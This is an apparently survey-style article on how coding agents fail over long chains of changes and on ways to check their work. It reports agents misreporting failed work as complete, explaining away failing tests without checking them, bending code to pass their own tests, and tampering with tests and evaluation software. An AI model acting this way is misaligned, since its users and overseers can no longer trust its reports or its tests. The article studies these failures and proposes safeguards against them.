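*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) uses much bigger tasks. Each of its 69 tasks has 5 to 15 steps, with a time limit of two to four hours per step. One step, for example, is to upgrade an interpreter from one version of the language Lua to the next. The best of nine models, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the steps but passed every step in only 18.5% of its attempts. Across all models, 70.2% of steps succeeded when the previous step had succeeded, compared with 14.1% when it had failed. The researchers did not test the later steps starting from correct code, so we can't tell how much of this gap comes from inherited mistakes and how much from some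 tasks being hard throughout.

### Why agents don't notice

The agents in BOBA-Bench ran some test before 97% of their submissions, so failing to run tests is rarely the problem. But submissions made after a passing run failed their hidden tests almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% compared with 8.6%). As with the members' price of 170, an agent's tests can be based on the same misreading of the request as its code.

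Agents look for older mistakes even less often. In *FeatureArc*, they did not notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, so the main difficulty was finding the error. Three language models made these judgements from records of the agents' work, and a researcher agreed with them in 56 of 60 sampled cases.

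Agents also dismissed signs of mistakes. In 367 stages, the last test they ran had failed. In 321 of these, they said the failure was unrelated to their work or older than it, but they had checked that explanation on the code they started with in only 23. Zeng and colleagues describe an agent that reversed the order of a mail command's inputs to pass a test it had written itself, although the official specification in its workspace gave the correct order.

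The agent often then leaves the problem out of its final report to the next agent and the user. In 52% of the failed steps in *Multi-step SWE*, the agent reported the work as complete and mentioned no shortcoming. Lack of time can't explain most of the failures, because only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. Reports of completion were more reliable from some models than from others. When Claude Opus 5.5 reported completion without naming any gaps, the step had failed 26% of the time, compared with 82% for Grok 4.7.

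An agent's report can be false even when its code is correct. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the pull request it was supposed to update was unchanged.

### Asking another model to judge the work

Cuadron and Gupta tested whether reviewing models could catch mistakes that the model writing the code had missed. They collected 1,090 wrong implementations from their chains and paired each with a correct one by the same model for the same request. Ten models reviewed all 2,180 without knowing which model had written them. The reviewers could run the code and write tests, but on average they judged 53% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

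As reviewers, the four Claude models, the two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. They also accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, rejecting 23% of the wrong implementations and 8% of the correct ones. If it reviewed 100 changes, five of them wrong, it would reject about one of the wrong changes and seven or eight of the correct ones, so most of its warnings would be false alarms.

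The experiment is a hard test of reviewing because each wrong implementation had already passed its author's own checks, which removes many obvious errors. Some of the "wrong" implementations may also satisfy their specification and fail only because a hidden test is too strict, and a reviewer would be right to accept those. The result is therefore weak evidence of how models review ordinary changes, but it suggests that a second model is a poor safeguard against the mistakes that agents miss.

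### What one message can repair

The researchers next gave agents a small amount of outside help. Whenever hidden tests failed after a request, the agent received the specification and a message that verification had failed, with no details of what was wrong. It then had one chance to repair the code, in a fresh conversation, before the next request. Agents received no message after a failure at request 20.

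Average completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3, and was statistically significant for seven of the ten models. But the share of attempts with a regression also rose, by 3 to 9 points. An agent in a new conversation has to relearn how the code works before it can fix it, and sometimes breaks something else while doing so.

The models repaired more failures when the message named the failing tests. In one round, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of failures with the test names, compared with 16.8% with the bare message. GPT-6.1 Sol repaired 37.1%, compared with 12.6%. Four rounds of the bare message did not reach these rates. But repairs with named tests broke working behaviour more often, in about 12% of rounds compared with 5% to 7% with the bare message.

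In separate runs, where the agent kept one conversation for the whole chain of requests, repairing a mistake seemed to remove its effect on later work. The next request failed 3% to 12% of the time after a repaired mistake and 23% to 31% of the time after an unrepaired one. The repair itself may not explain the whole difference, because the mistakes an agent can repair may be milder.

The same kind of run also tested an unreliable checker. GPT-5.6 completed 44 of 100 chains without a checker, 60 with one that was always right, 58 with one that wrongly rejected a tenth of correct submissions, and 47 with one that wrongly rejected half. An occasional false alarm therefore does little harm, at least while the agent still remembers the work.

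More detailed feedback doesn't guarantee a repair. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) told agents which stated requirements they had failed to meet. The strongest of 12 models completed 72.1% of the 61 tasks, but across all models, agents repaired only 15.4% of failed stages within two corrective revisions.

### Failures that may be the benchmark's fault

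Language models wrote the specifications in BOBA-Bench, and no human has yet reviewed them. Three other models compared each one with its hidden tests to look for missing information. Two models also attempted the requests one at a time and together solved 78%. Neither could solve another 20% in up to 16 tries, possibly because those requests were hard or their specifications were incomplete. Inside the chains, the agents did only slightly worse on these unsolved requests than on the others, so the unsolved requests don't explain the low completion rates.

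The failures themselves raise a bigger doubt. GPT-5.6 examined all 4,787 failed requests from the first attempts and suspected that the benchmark was at fault in a third of them, usually because a hidden test seemed stricter than the specification. Claude Fable 5.1 then reran the code for those cases and for others that GPT-5.6 had left unlabelled, 1,733 in all:

| Result of rerunning the code | Failures | Share of all 4,787 |
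|---|---|---|
| The test was at fault | 795 | 16.6% |
| The agent was at fault | 743 | 15.5% |
| Undecided | 195 | 4.1% |

The benchmark therefore caused about one failure in six, or one in five if it also caused every undecided case. These figures are rough because no person checked the labels used here, and in an earlier round of labelling, two model judges assigned the same cause only 55% of the time.

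Correcting for such faults would raise the completion rates without changing the pattern. If agents cause a first failure in 5% of requests and the correction removes a sixth of those failures, the rate falls to about 4.2%. The share of chains that complete 20 requests without a failure then rises from 36% to 43%.

The results also cover only Python projects, and half of these had 424 lines of code or fewer when their first chain began, far fewer than the projects in SWE-bench have. In a large codebase, agents could overlook more callers, but they may also have a much better test suite.

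### Regressions in SWE-CI and FeatureArc

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) uses longer stretches of history. Each of its 100 tasks starts from an old version of a Python project and aims at one that is on average 233 days and 71 commits later. In each round, an "architect" agent reads the tests that still fail and writes up to five requirements, and a "programmer" agent edits the code to meet them. The evaluation software then runs the tests, and the cycle repeats for up to 20 rounds.

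The score for a round depends on how many tests pass. Let *n* be that number, *n*₀ the number that passed at the start, and *n*\* the number that pass in the target version:

```
change = (n - n0) / (n* - n0)   if n is at least n0
change = (n - n0) / n0          if n is below n0
```

If 500 tests passed at the start and 600 pass in the target, a version that passes 540 scores 0.4. An agent that makes 60 more tests pass but breaks 20 others also scores 0.4, so the score can hide regressions. The overall score averages the rounds and can give later ones more weight, to reward code that remains easy to change.

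The researchers therefore also measured the zero-regression rate, the share of tasks in which no passing test ever broke. It was below 25% for most of the 20 models, and only two Claude Opus models exceeded 50%. These models date from March or earlier, and newer models from the same company always got higher overall scores. The instructions barred both agents from running tests, so the programmer agent couldn't catch a regression before submitting. The low rates are good evidence that agents break working code during long maintenance when they can't run tests, but they don't show how often a current agent would break it if it could.

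Chen and colleagues also report that regressions became more frequent in later rounds for most models (12 of 20), but chance alone would produce a similar number.

In *FeatureArc*, Wang and colleagues found regressions to be less common than *SWE-CI* and BOBA-Bench did, but much of the apparent disagreement comes from the length of the chains. Among *FeatureArc* runs in which every stage passed its new tests, 7.3% ended with part of the feature broken. Among runs whose finished feature worked, 3.3% had broken something else in the project. These figures leave out runs that had already failed in other ways. An average task has only 3.6 stages, so 7.3% is roughly 3% for each stage after the first. That is similar to the rate in BOBA-Bench, where 23% to 43% over 20 requests is 1% to 3% per request.

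Agents also seem to struggle with combining features. In *EvoWeb* (2026), agents handled 320 successive requests on 32 web applications. They did worse when features from different requests had to work together than on new or older features alone, and runtime errors became more frequent as requests accumulated.

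## Whether code that passes its tests can be merged and maintained

Tests check what a program does, not how its code is arranged. Suppose the shop's agents had got the free-delivery rule right but had written the threshold of 100 into both `price` and the delivery code. Every test would pass, including any hidden ones. If the shop later raised the discount threshold to 120 and an agent changed it only in `price`, orders from 100 to 119 would still get free delivery, although they no longer qualified for the discount.

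A program is maintainable if people or agents can go on changing it without much effort or breakage. Several kinds of poor structure pass every test today and make a later regression more likely:

| Problem | In the shop's code | What goes wrong later |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Two functions each contain the discount threshold | An agent updates one and misses the other |
| Tangled control flow | One long function handles members, coupons and wholesale orders in nested conditions | An edit for coupons also changes wholesale prices |
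| Ignored conventions | Every function but the new one logs its changes to an order | An "undo" feature that reads the log can't reverse the new function's changes |
| A design that blocks the next change | Every function assumes a single currency | Adding a second currency means editing all of them |

Tangled control flow also weakens a test suite. Six yes-or-no conditions in one function can combine in 64 ways, and few suites try them all. Two independent functions with three conditions each have only 16 combinations in total.

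### What maintainers made of patches that passed

Maintainers, who decide what goes into an open-source project, look for such problems when they review a change. In a study published in March 2026, METR had four maintainers review 296 agent patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. The patches came from four Claude models and GPT-5, and 265 of them had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any request.

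The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Some refusals therefore reflect differences in taste or changed standards rather than bad code. METR adjusted for this by dividing the agents' merge rates by 0.68, so a merge rate of 34% becomes 50%.

The merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score with the adjustment and 35 points below without it. These gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR says that roughly half of the passing patches were not fit to merge, even allowing for noise, though these averages give 42%.

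The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and the human patches averaged about 90%. When METR counted every patch rated above 80% as a success, the gap was much the same, so fussiness about final details doesn't seem to explain it.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches included poor code quality, such as verbose code or ignoring the project's standards, breaking other code, and failing to fix the reported problem. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models.

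The 24-point gap reflects functional faults as well as poor maintainability, because some of the refused patches were wrong. The audits of SWE-bench Verified found that roughly one in ten passing patches was wrong, so functional faults probably explain only part of the gap, unless the maintainers noticed many faults that the audits missed.

METR does not conclude that agents cannot write mergeable code, mainly because each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after the maintainer's comments. Better prompts or a round of feedback might fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also had no continuous integration results and may have recognised some of the human patches, which would have favoured the human contributors. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

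The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. Merge rates seemed to be rising about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but that evidence is weak. Counting only the leading model of each period shrinks the difference to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, and the trend was reversed on scikit-learn.

### FrontierCode 2.0

The best evidence about current models on this question comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The agent gets a short request and has to work out from the codebase what else the maintainer would expect.

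No maintainer reads the agents' patches. Instead, the maintainers write down in advance what they would require, and software applies their criteria. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe the checks, which the second version largely keeps:

| Question | How the benchmark answers it |
|---|---|
| Does the change work? | Hidden tests, which a language model can adapt to the names the agent chose |
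| Do the old behaviour, the build and the style checks survive? | The project's own commands |
| Are the agent's tests any good? | They have to fail on the old code |
| Did the agent change only what it needed to? | Limits on the files and the number of lines |
| Is the code well written? | A language model scores it against the maintainer's description |

One task involved a C++ program that printed warnings from many places. The agent had to write a function, `LOG_WARNING`, and send every warning through it. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently did this:

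```
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr     << "second line\n";
```

`LOG_WARNING` currently writes to `std::cerr`, the error output, so users see the right text and a test of the output passes. But if someone later makes `LOG_WARNING` write to a file, only the first line will go there, because the patch writes the rest directly to `std::cerr`. The maintainer had specified that this fault would block a merge, so the patch scored zero.

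A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Any other patch earns a weighted share of the points for all the criteria, including minor ones such as readability. The benchmark's score is the average over all patches. If six patches in ten have no blocking fault and those six earn 80% of the points on average, the score is 48%. The share of patches without a blocking fault is therefore at least as high as the score, and a score of 48% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 48% of the patches.

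Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, made the tasks harder. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines. The new version also puts more weight on thoroughness, for example by requiring an agent to fix a bug in a neighbouring piece of code when the request mentions it in only one place. With each model at its best setting, the scores were:

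| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 49.1% in a comparison by Anthropic, its developer. More computing did not always help, as Fable scored lower at its maximum effort setting, which cost $44.70 per task on average, than at the setting below.

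Cognition has a commercial interest in these results because it sells a coding agent and trains its own models. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promoted one of those models with a score of 50% on version 1.1. The new version doesn't favor that model, which dropped from third to sixth of the eight in the table. But the tasks are private, so outsiders can't check whether the criteria are fair. Lu and colleagues claim 81% fewer grading errors than other leading benchmarks, but elsewhere in the same post they describe the 81% as a reduction in false passes relative to SWE-bench Pro alone.

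The benchmark's standard may also be higher than the projects' own. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because reviewers found edge cases that the original missed. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of merged human patches, so a human programmer working alone would probably also score well below 100%. The benchmark is good evidence that leading models still leave faults a careful maintainer would object to, but not that they leave more of them than people do.

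### SlopCodeBench

METR and Cognition judge each change separately. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to code as changes accumulate, by having agents build programs from scratch and then repeatedly extend them. The benchmark has 36 problems with three to eight stages each, for a total of 196 stages. At each stage, the agent starts a new conversation, receives a new specification, and works on the code it wrote earlier, without ever seeing the tests. The specification describes only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to design the internal structure.

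In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first stage covers only Python files, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific rules through its first version will have to rewrite much of it twice.

None of the 15 models completed a whole problem without failing a test. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of stages, or 28.1% excluding tests from earlier stages.

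The researchers measured two kinds of decline in the code, which they call structural erosion and verbosity. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity found in functions that are already complex. Complexity here means cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly one more than the number of decisions in it. The shop's `price` function with the members' discount has two `if` statements, so its complexity is 3.

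```
mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of the functions with complexity above 10
          / mass of all functions
```

Suppose the shop's order code consists of three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `refund` | 5 | 16 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| `delivery` | 5 | 16 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| `checkout` | 12 | 25 | 12 × 5 = 60 |

Only `checkout` has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 60 / 100, or 0.60. Suppose an agent adds gift cards and gift wrapping, which need four decisions each. If it puts them all into `checkout`, that function grows to a complexity of 20 and, say, 49 lines. Its mass becomes 140, and erosion rises to 140 / 180, or 0.78. If the agent instead writes two new functions the size of `refund`, erosion falls to 60 / 140, or 0.43, ignoring the lines that call them.

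Verbosity is the share of lines that the program could probably do without:

```
verbosity = lines that are duplicated or match a wasteful pattern
            / all lines
```

Orlanski and colleagues wrote 137 such patterns, based on what they had seen in models' code and on common advice. A line that is duplicated and also matches a pattern counts once. If a 200-line program has 40 duplicated lines and 30 that match a pattern, with 10 lines in both groups, its verbosity is 60 / 200, or 0.30.

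Erosion rose during 77% of runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions went from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The function repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven command-line options, when one helper function would have been enough. Copying also drove verbosity in general, since the density of duplicated code grew by 96% and the density of wasteful patterns by only 0.3%.

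### The comparison with human projects

For comparison, the researchers measured 473 Python projects by people, from hobby code to major frameworks, at up to 30 randomly chosen points in each project's history:

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Typical rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
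| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

Human code also tends to get worse, and verbosity rose in nearly as large a share of the human projects. The level differs, and apparently the speed does too. The difference in speed is hard to interpret because a step in the agent column is a whole new feature in a small program, while a step in the human column is the interval between two sampled commits, often in a program so large that the average barely moves. The human projects are also ones that people have kept maintaining, and the researchers did not have programmers attempt the 36 problems.

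A high score isn't always a fault. The widely used library *transformers* has a verbosity of 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because its separate files for each family of models repeat much of the same code. The erosion formula also has an abrupt cut-off. A function with a complexity of 10 adds nothing to erosion, but if it has one more decision, its whole mass counts.

The researchers then tried to prevent the problem by giving three models an "anti-slop" prompt that warned against very large functions, long chains of conditions, needless checks and similar habits.

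| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Stages passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

The code was much cleaner from the start, but on average it then got worse about as fast as before. GPT-5.4's code instead improved between the first stage and the last. The prompt names several of the habits that the two measures count, so some improvement was to be expected. The prompt did not make the programs work better. GPT-5.5 passed 11 fewer stages with it, although a few early mistakes could cause a drop that large, because they count against every later stage. A second prompt, which told the models to plan first and tidy up at the end, had similar but smaller effects on the code.

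It is doubtful that erosion does any harm within these few stages. It had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next stage (−0.018), while the number of lines had a stronger one (−0.212). Erosion was also weakly correlated with the cost of the next stage (0.167), and the number of lines more strongly (0.502). The study clearly shows that agents' code becomes more tangled as they extend it, but it does not show that this soon leads to regressions.

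### When somebody else has to extend the code

A more direct test of maintainability is to have someone change the code. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) did this with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers, in *Echoes of AI*. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, other developers received one of the resulting programs at random and extended it without AI. They took about as long to extend programs written with AI as those written without, and the code they produced was of about the same quality. Neither difference was statistically significant.

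The experiment avoids the main weakness of code measures because it tests what maintainers care about. But a developer could reject or rewrite anything the assistant suggested, so the result doesn't directly apply to agents that work alone. The experiment also covered only one later change to one application, and its finding of no significant difference doesn't rule out a small penalty.

The authorship comparison in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* does concern agents working alone, and it too found almost no penalty, but it covered only code that had passed every hidden test so far. This partly explains why its result differs from that of METR's study. A patch that a maintainer rejected because it broke other code or missed the point of the request would often have failed BOBA's hidden tests and been excluded. Such faults do harm later work, as the same researchers found when they let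 agents continue from silent misses.

The agents in SlopCodeBench also had much more freedom to design badly. BOBA's specifications came from the tests of real projects, so they probably settled many of the names and divisions that a good design needs. Borg and colleagues' participants started from an existing application whose structure they could follow. SlopCodeBench's agents started with an empty folder and made every design decision themselves, including how to prepare for features they did not know about.

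Poor structure can also make changes more expensive well before it makes them fail. The average cost of a stage in SlopCodeBench more than doubled between the start and end of a problem, though larger programs would cost more to extend even if they were well designed. BOBA's comparison would not measure this extra effort. An agent can reread a 240-line function every time it edits it, but a person who has to do the same may well reject the patch. That decision is reasonable even if the next agent could work with the code.

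None of these studies covers the years over which people usually maintain software. BOBA's chains stop after 20 requests and SlopCodeBench's problems after at most eight stages. SlopCodeBench's rising curves are still the closest evidence for what would happen if the shop let agents add features for three years without anyone tidying up. The shop could track how long requests of similar size take, how much the agent costs and how many regressions occur. If those figures rise from one quarter to the next, the code's structure is a likely cause, even if every test still passes.

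## Stronger checks before a change is merged

### Acceptance tests that the agent can't edit

An acceptance test checks for a result agreed on by the people who asked for the change, such as a total of 171 for a member's order of 200. The test protects best when the agent can run it but can't change it, as the members' discount example showed.

Telling the agent not to edit the tests is weak protection, as the Claude models in *ImpossibleBench* showed. It is safer to have the continuous integration server restore the original test files before it runs anything. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of programs with proofs, uses this method. Its grader copies only the parts that the agent may edit into a fresh copy of the project. This protection should also cover the scripts that run the tests, because the agents in *The Verification Horizon* tampered with evaluation software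 more often than with tests.

Stronger checks mainly require time from somebody who knows what the program is for. In *Agentic Coding and Agentic Software Testing Go Together*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng recommends concentrating tests on the code that other code builds on. A fault in a page's layout is usually obvious, but Ng describes a bug that corrupted a database record only in rare cases and took a long time to find. The shop should write acceptance tests for `price` before it writes any for how its pages look.

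Acceptance tests can also be wrong. The Qwen Team found that tasks its model never solved were much more likely to have unclear instructions or mismatched tests than tasks it usually solved. So if an agent keeps failing a protected test, the test's owner should check the test as well as the code. The owner must also update the test when the shop changes its rules. Otherwise an agent may bring back the old behaviour, as Claude Fable 5 did when it restored the colon in lkml.

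### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on every mutant. If at least one test fails, the suite has detected the mutant. Otherwise, the mutant survives.

```
mutation score = mutants detected / (all mutants - equivalent mutants)
```

An equivalent mutant looks different but behaves the same, so no test can detect it. For whole-number totals, changing `total >= 100` to `total > 99` produces one. These are six other mutants of the shop's original `price` function:

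| Changed code | Tests at 50 and 200 | With a test at 100 | With tests at 100 and 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total < 100` | detected | detected | detected |
| `total * 91 / 100` | detected | detected | detected |
| `return 0` for small orders | detected | detected | detected |
| `total > 100` | survives | detected | detected |
| `total >= 101` | survives | detected | detected |
| `total >= 99` | survives | survives | detected |
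| Score | 3/6 (50%) | 5/6 (83%) | 6/6 (100%) |

The fourth mutant changes "at least 100" to "more than 100", which is the same mistake the agent made. It survives until somebody adds a test that an order of exactly 100 costs 90. If the shop had run a mutation tool before asking for the members' discount, the surviving mutant would have shown that this test was missing.

The mutation score can mislead when the program is already wrong. Suppose the shop runs the tool after the agent's edit, when the code has the wrong rule, `total > 100`, and a test expects an order of 100 to cost 100. The tool plants the correct rule, `total >= 100`, as a fault, the test fails, and the score goes up.

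Mutation testing is also slow, because each mutant needs its own test run. With a suite that takes 47 minutes, 100 mutants would take more than three days on one machine. To save time, teams can mutate only the lines that a change touches and run only the tests that execute those lines.

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that plants fewer faults and selects them by the type of problem they cause. The tool gives a language model a past privacy bug and a piece of code, and the model writes a version of the code with a similar bug. If the existing tests miss the bug, the tool prompts the model to write a test that passes on the original code and fails on the buggy version.

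The tool took 10,795 classes from Meta's Android apps and generated 9,095 mutants that the existing tests missed. It classified 4,660 of them as real faults rather than equivalent mutants, and produced 571 tests. Almost half of these tests (277) ran no new lines of code, so selecting tests by coverage alone would have discarded them. Engineers accepted 73% of the 191 tests they reviewed. Of the tests they rated for relevance to privacy, they judged only 36% to be possibly or definitely relevant.

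Equivalent mutants waste computing time, and no program can recognize all of them. In a sample of 381 mutants checked by hand, 36% were equivalent. Many differed from the original only by a comment, such as one describing a bug that the model had not introduced. Once the tool stripped out the added comments and discarded identical copies, it recognized 96% of the equivalent mutants.

A model can also use surviving mutants as feedback. In *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025), this produced mutation scores of about 89% on two collections of small Java exercises.

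### Tests written for a single change

Meta also generates tests that it hopes will fail. A just-in-time test passes on the old code and fails on a proposed change, which shows that the change has altered some behaviour. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, describe the most successful version:

1. A language model reads the change and its description, and infers what the change is for and what could go wrong.
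2. It plants those faults in the old code.
3. It writes tests that pass on the old code and fail on the planted faults.
4. The system runs the tests on the proposed change and keeps any that fail.

The researchers compared this with three simpler methods:

| Aim of the generated tests | Tests | Passed on old code, failed on new | Share of changes with such a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the old code | 4,499 | 89 (2.0%) | 3.6% |
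| Detect general mutants of the old code | 754 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| Tell the new code from the old | 1,621 | 41 (2.5%) | 4.0% |
| Detect faults inferred from the change's purpose | 811 | 52 (6.4%) | 7.9% |

Most of the differences are intended, so someone has to pick out the regressions. Ranking the failures with fixed rules and a panel of language models cut human review by about 70%. The researchers then contacted 41 engineers about suspicious changes. Eight confirmed a real problem, and four of those problems would have caused serious failures in production.

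Four out of five questions were therefore false alarms. Becker and colleagues consider this acceptable because an engineer could dismiss one within a few minutes. The engineer sees a question about the behaviour before any test code. The shop's developer would read something like "An order of 100 used to cost 90 and now costs 100. Is that expected?"

The study doesn't report how many regressions the tests missed. Meta ran them overnight, only on changes that another system had rated as risky, because generating enough tests takes a lot of computing. Like any comparison with the old version, the method also can't show whether a new feature is correct. Meta (2026) recommends these tests for agent-written code because nobody has to review or maintain them. But the tests don't stay in the codebase, so they won't catch regressions caused by later changes.

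### Property-based testing

A property-based test gives a rule that should hold for every valid input, not the expected result for one, and a program generates the inputs. If the shop wants members to pay 5% less than other customers would for the same order, a test using the Python tool Hypothesis could be:

```
@given(st.integers(1, 10_000))
def test_member_discount(total):
    expected = price(total) * 0.95
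    assert abs(price(total, member=True) - expected) < 0.001
```

The first line sets the inputs to whole numbers from 1 to 10,000. Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default, and if one fails, it searches for a smaller one that also fails. The agent's version takes 15% off for members, so it breaks the rule for every order above 100, and almost any set of random orders would reveal the error.

The same test misses the other fault, the lost discount at exactly 100. For that total, the agent's code charges non-members 100 and members 95, which is 5% less, so the rule holds. To catch this fault, the shop needs another property, that non-members pay 90% of the total on every order of at least 100. It also needs a generator that includes exactly 100 among the totals it produces, because randomly chosen totals would probably miss it.

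A property can also be too weak. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting function whose test checks only that the output is in order. A function that loses some items would pass.

Programmers have used property-based tests less than ordinary ones because good properties are hard to find. Agents now do much of that work. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent read the code and documentation of 100 Python packages, write properties and investigate the failures. The agent produced 984 bug reports. The researchers reviewed a sample of 50 from the better-ranked reports and judged 56% valid. At that rate, the computing cost about $10 per valid bug. One bug made NumPy return negative numbers from a distribution that should never produce them.

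Naziri and colleagues used the same method, with a newer model, on ten large programs, including compilers and databases. They filed 180 reports, 44 of which duplicated other people's recent reports. Maintainers confirmed 65 of the remaining 136, fixed 23, rejected three, and had not answered the rest. In one test, a scheduling tool listed a Monday run for a job that, according to the manual, should run only on Sundays, Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays.

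Sorting out the false alarms takes skilled people. Of 30 test failures that Naziri and colleagues sampled, only nine were real bugs. An agent also can't always tell a bug from a deliberate choice. In Maaz and colleagues' study, the agent reported that a function that calculates the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday, and the maintainers replied that this was intended because calendar systems differ.

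In *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 faults in 40 Python libraries to measure how many bugs agents miss. They chose faults that general random inputs would almost never trigger, so the agent had to work out from the documentation which inputs to generate. When told to write property-based tests, the models found between 42% and 83% of the faults. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81% with that instruction but stopped after exposing a single bug when given a more open-ended prompt.

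### Type checkers and static analysis

A type checker checks that each piece of code receives the kind of value it expects, without running the program. It would report an error if a page passed the text `"200"` to the function `price`, which expects a number. Other static analysis tools look for known kinds of mistake, such as using a variable before giving it a value.

These tools take little compute to run and examine code that no test reaches. In Python, a type checker is of little use unless programmers or agents write down the expected types. The tools also give false warnings. An agent can often silence a warning with a comment, so a team should review those comments and protect the tools' settings.

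Type checkers and compilers have little information about what a program is for. `total >= 100` and `total > 100` both compare two numbers, so a type checker accepts either. Liang and colleagues also point out that code can compile without behaving as a test requires. In Bun's port to Rust, code that compiled still contained 19 regressions.

### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover every input, including those that nobody thought to test. Somebody first writes a specification in a formal language. For the shop's original function, it might amount to this:

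```
requires:  total is a whole number, at least 0
ensures:   if total >= 100, the result is total × 90 / 100
           otherwise, the result is total
```

An agent then writes the code and a proof that it meets the specification. A program called a verifier checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the agent's reasoning. Code with `total > 100` could not pass, because the proof would fail for an order of 100.

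The guarantee is only as good as the specification, and each of these mistakes would let a wrong program through:

| Mistake in the specification | What a verified program could do |
|---|---|
| It says only that the result is never more than the total | Charge nothing for any order |
| It says "more than 100" instead of "at least 100" | Refuse the discount at exactly 100 |
| It covers `price` but not the refund page | Refund more than the customer paid |

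In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can write specifications that match a description in ordinary language. They turned 581 competition problems into specification tasks and ran each specification on known right and wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the tasks, and the other leading models on 51% to 58%. In the paper's introductory example, a specification for finding the first place where a number appears in a list wrongly accepts any place where it appears. A language model asked to judge the specifications missed 26% of the failures found by running them.

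Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, brought proofs to the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They compared how often Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests with different kinds of help:

| What the model received | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| Only the usual task | 85.0% |
| A verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| The location of the fix | 88.2% |
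| A correct formal specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |
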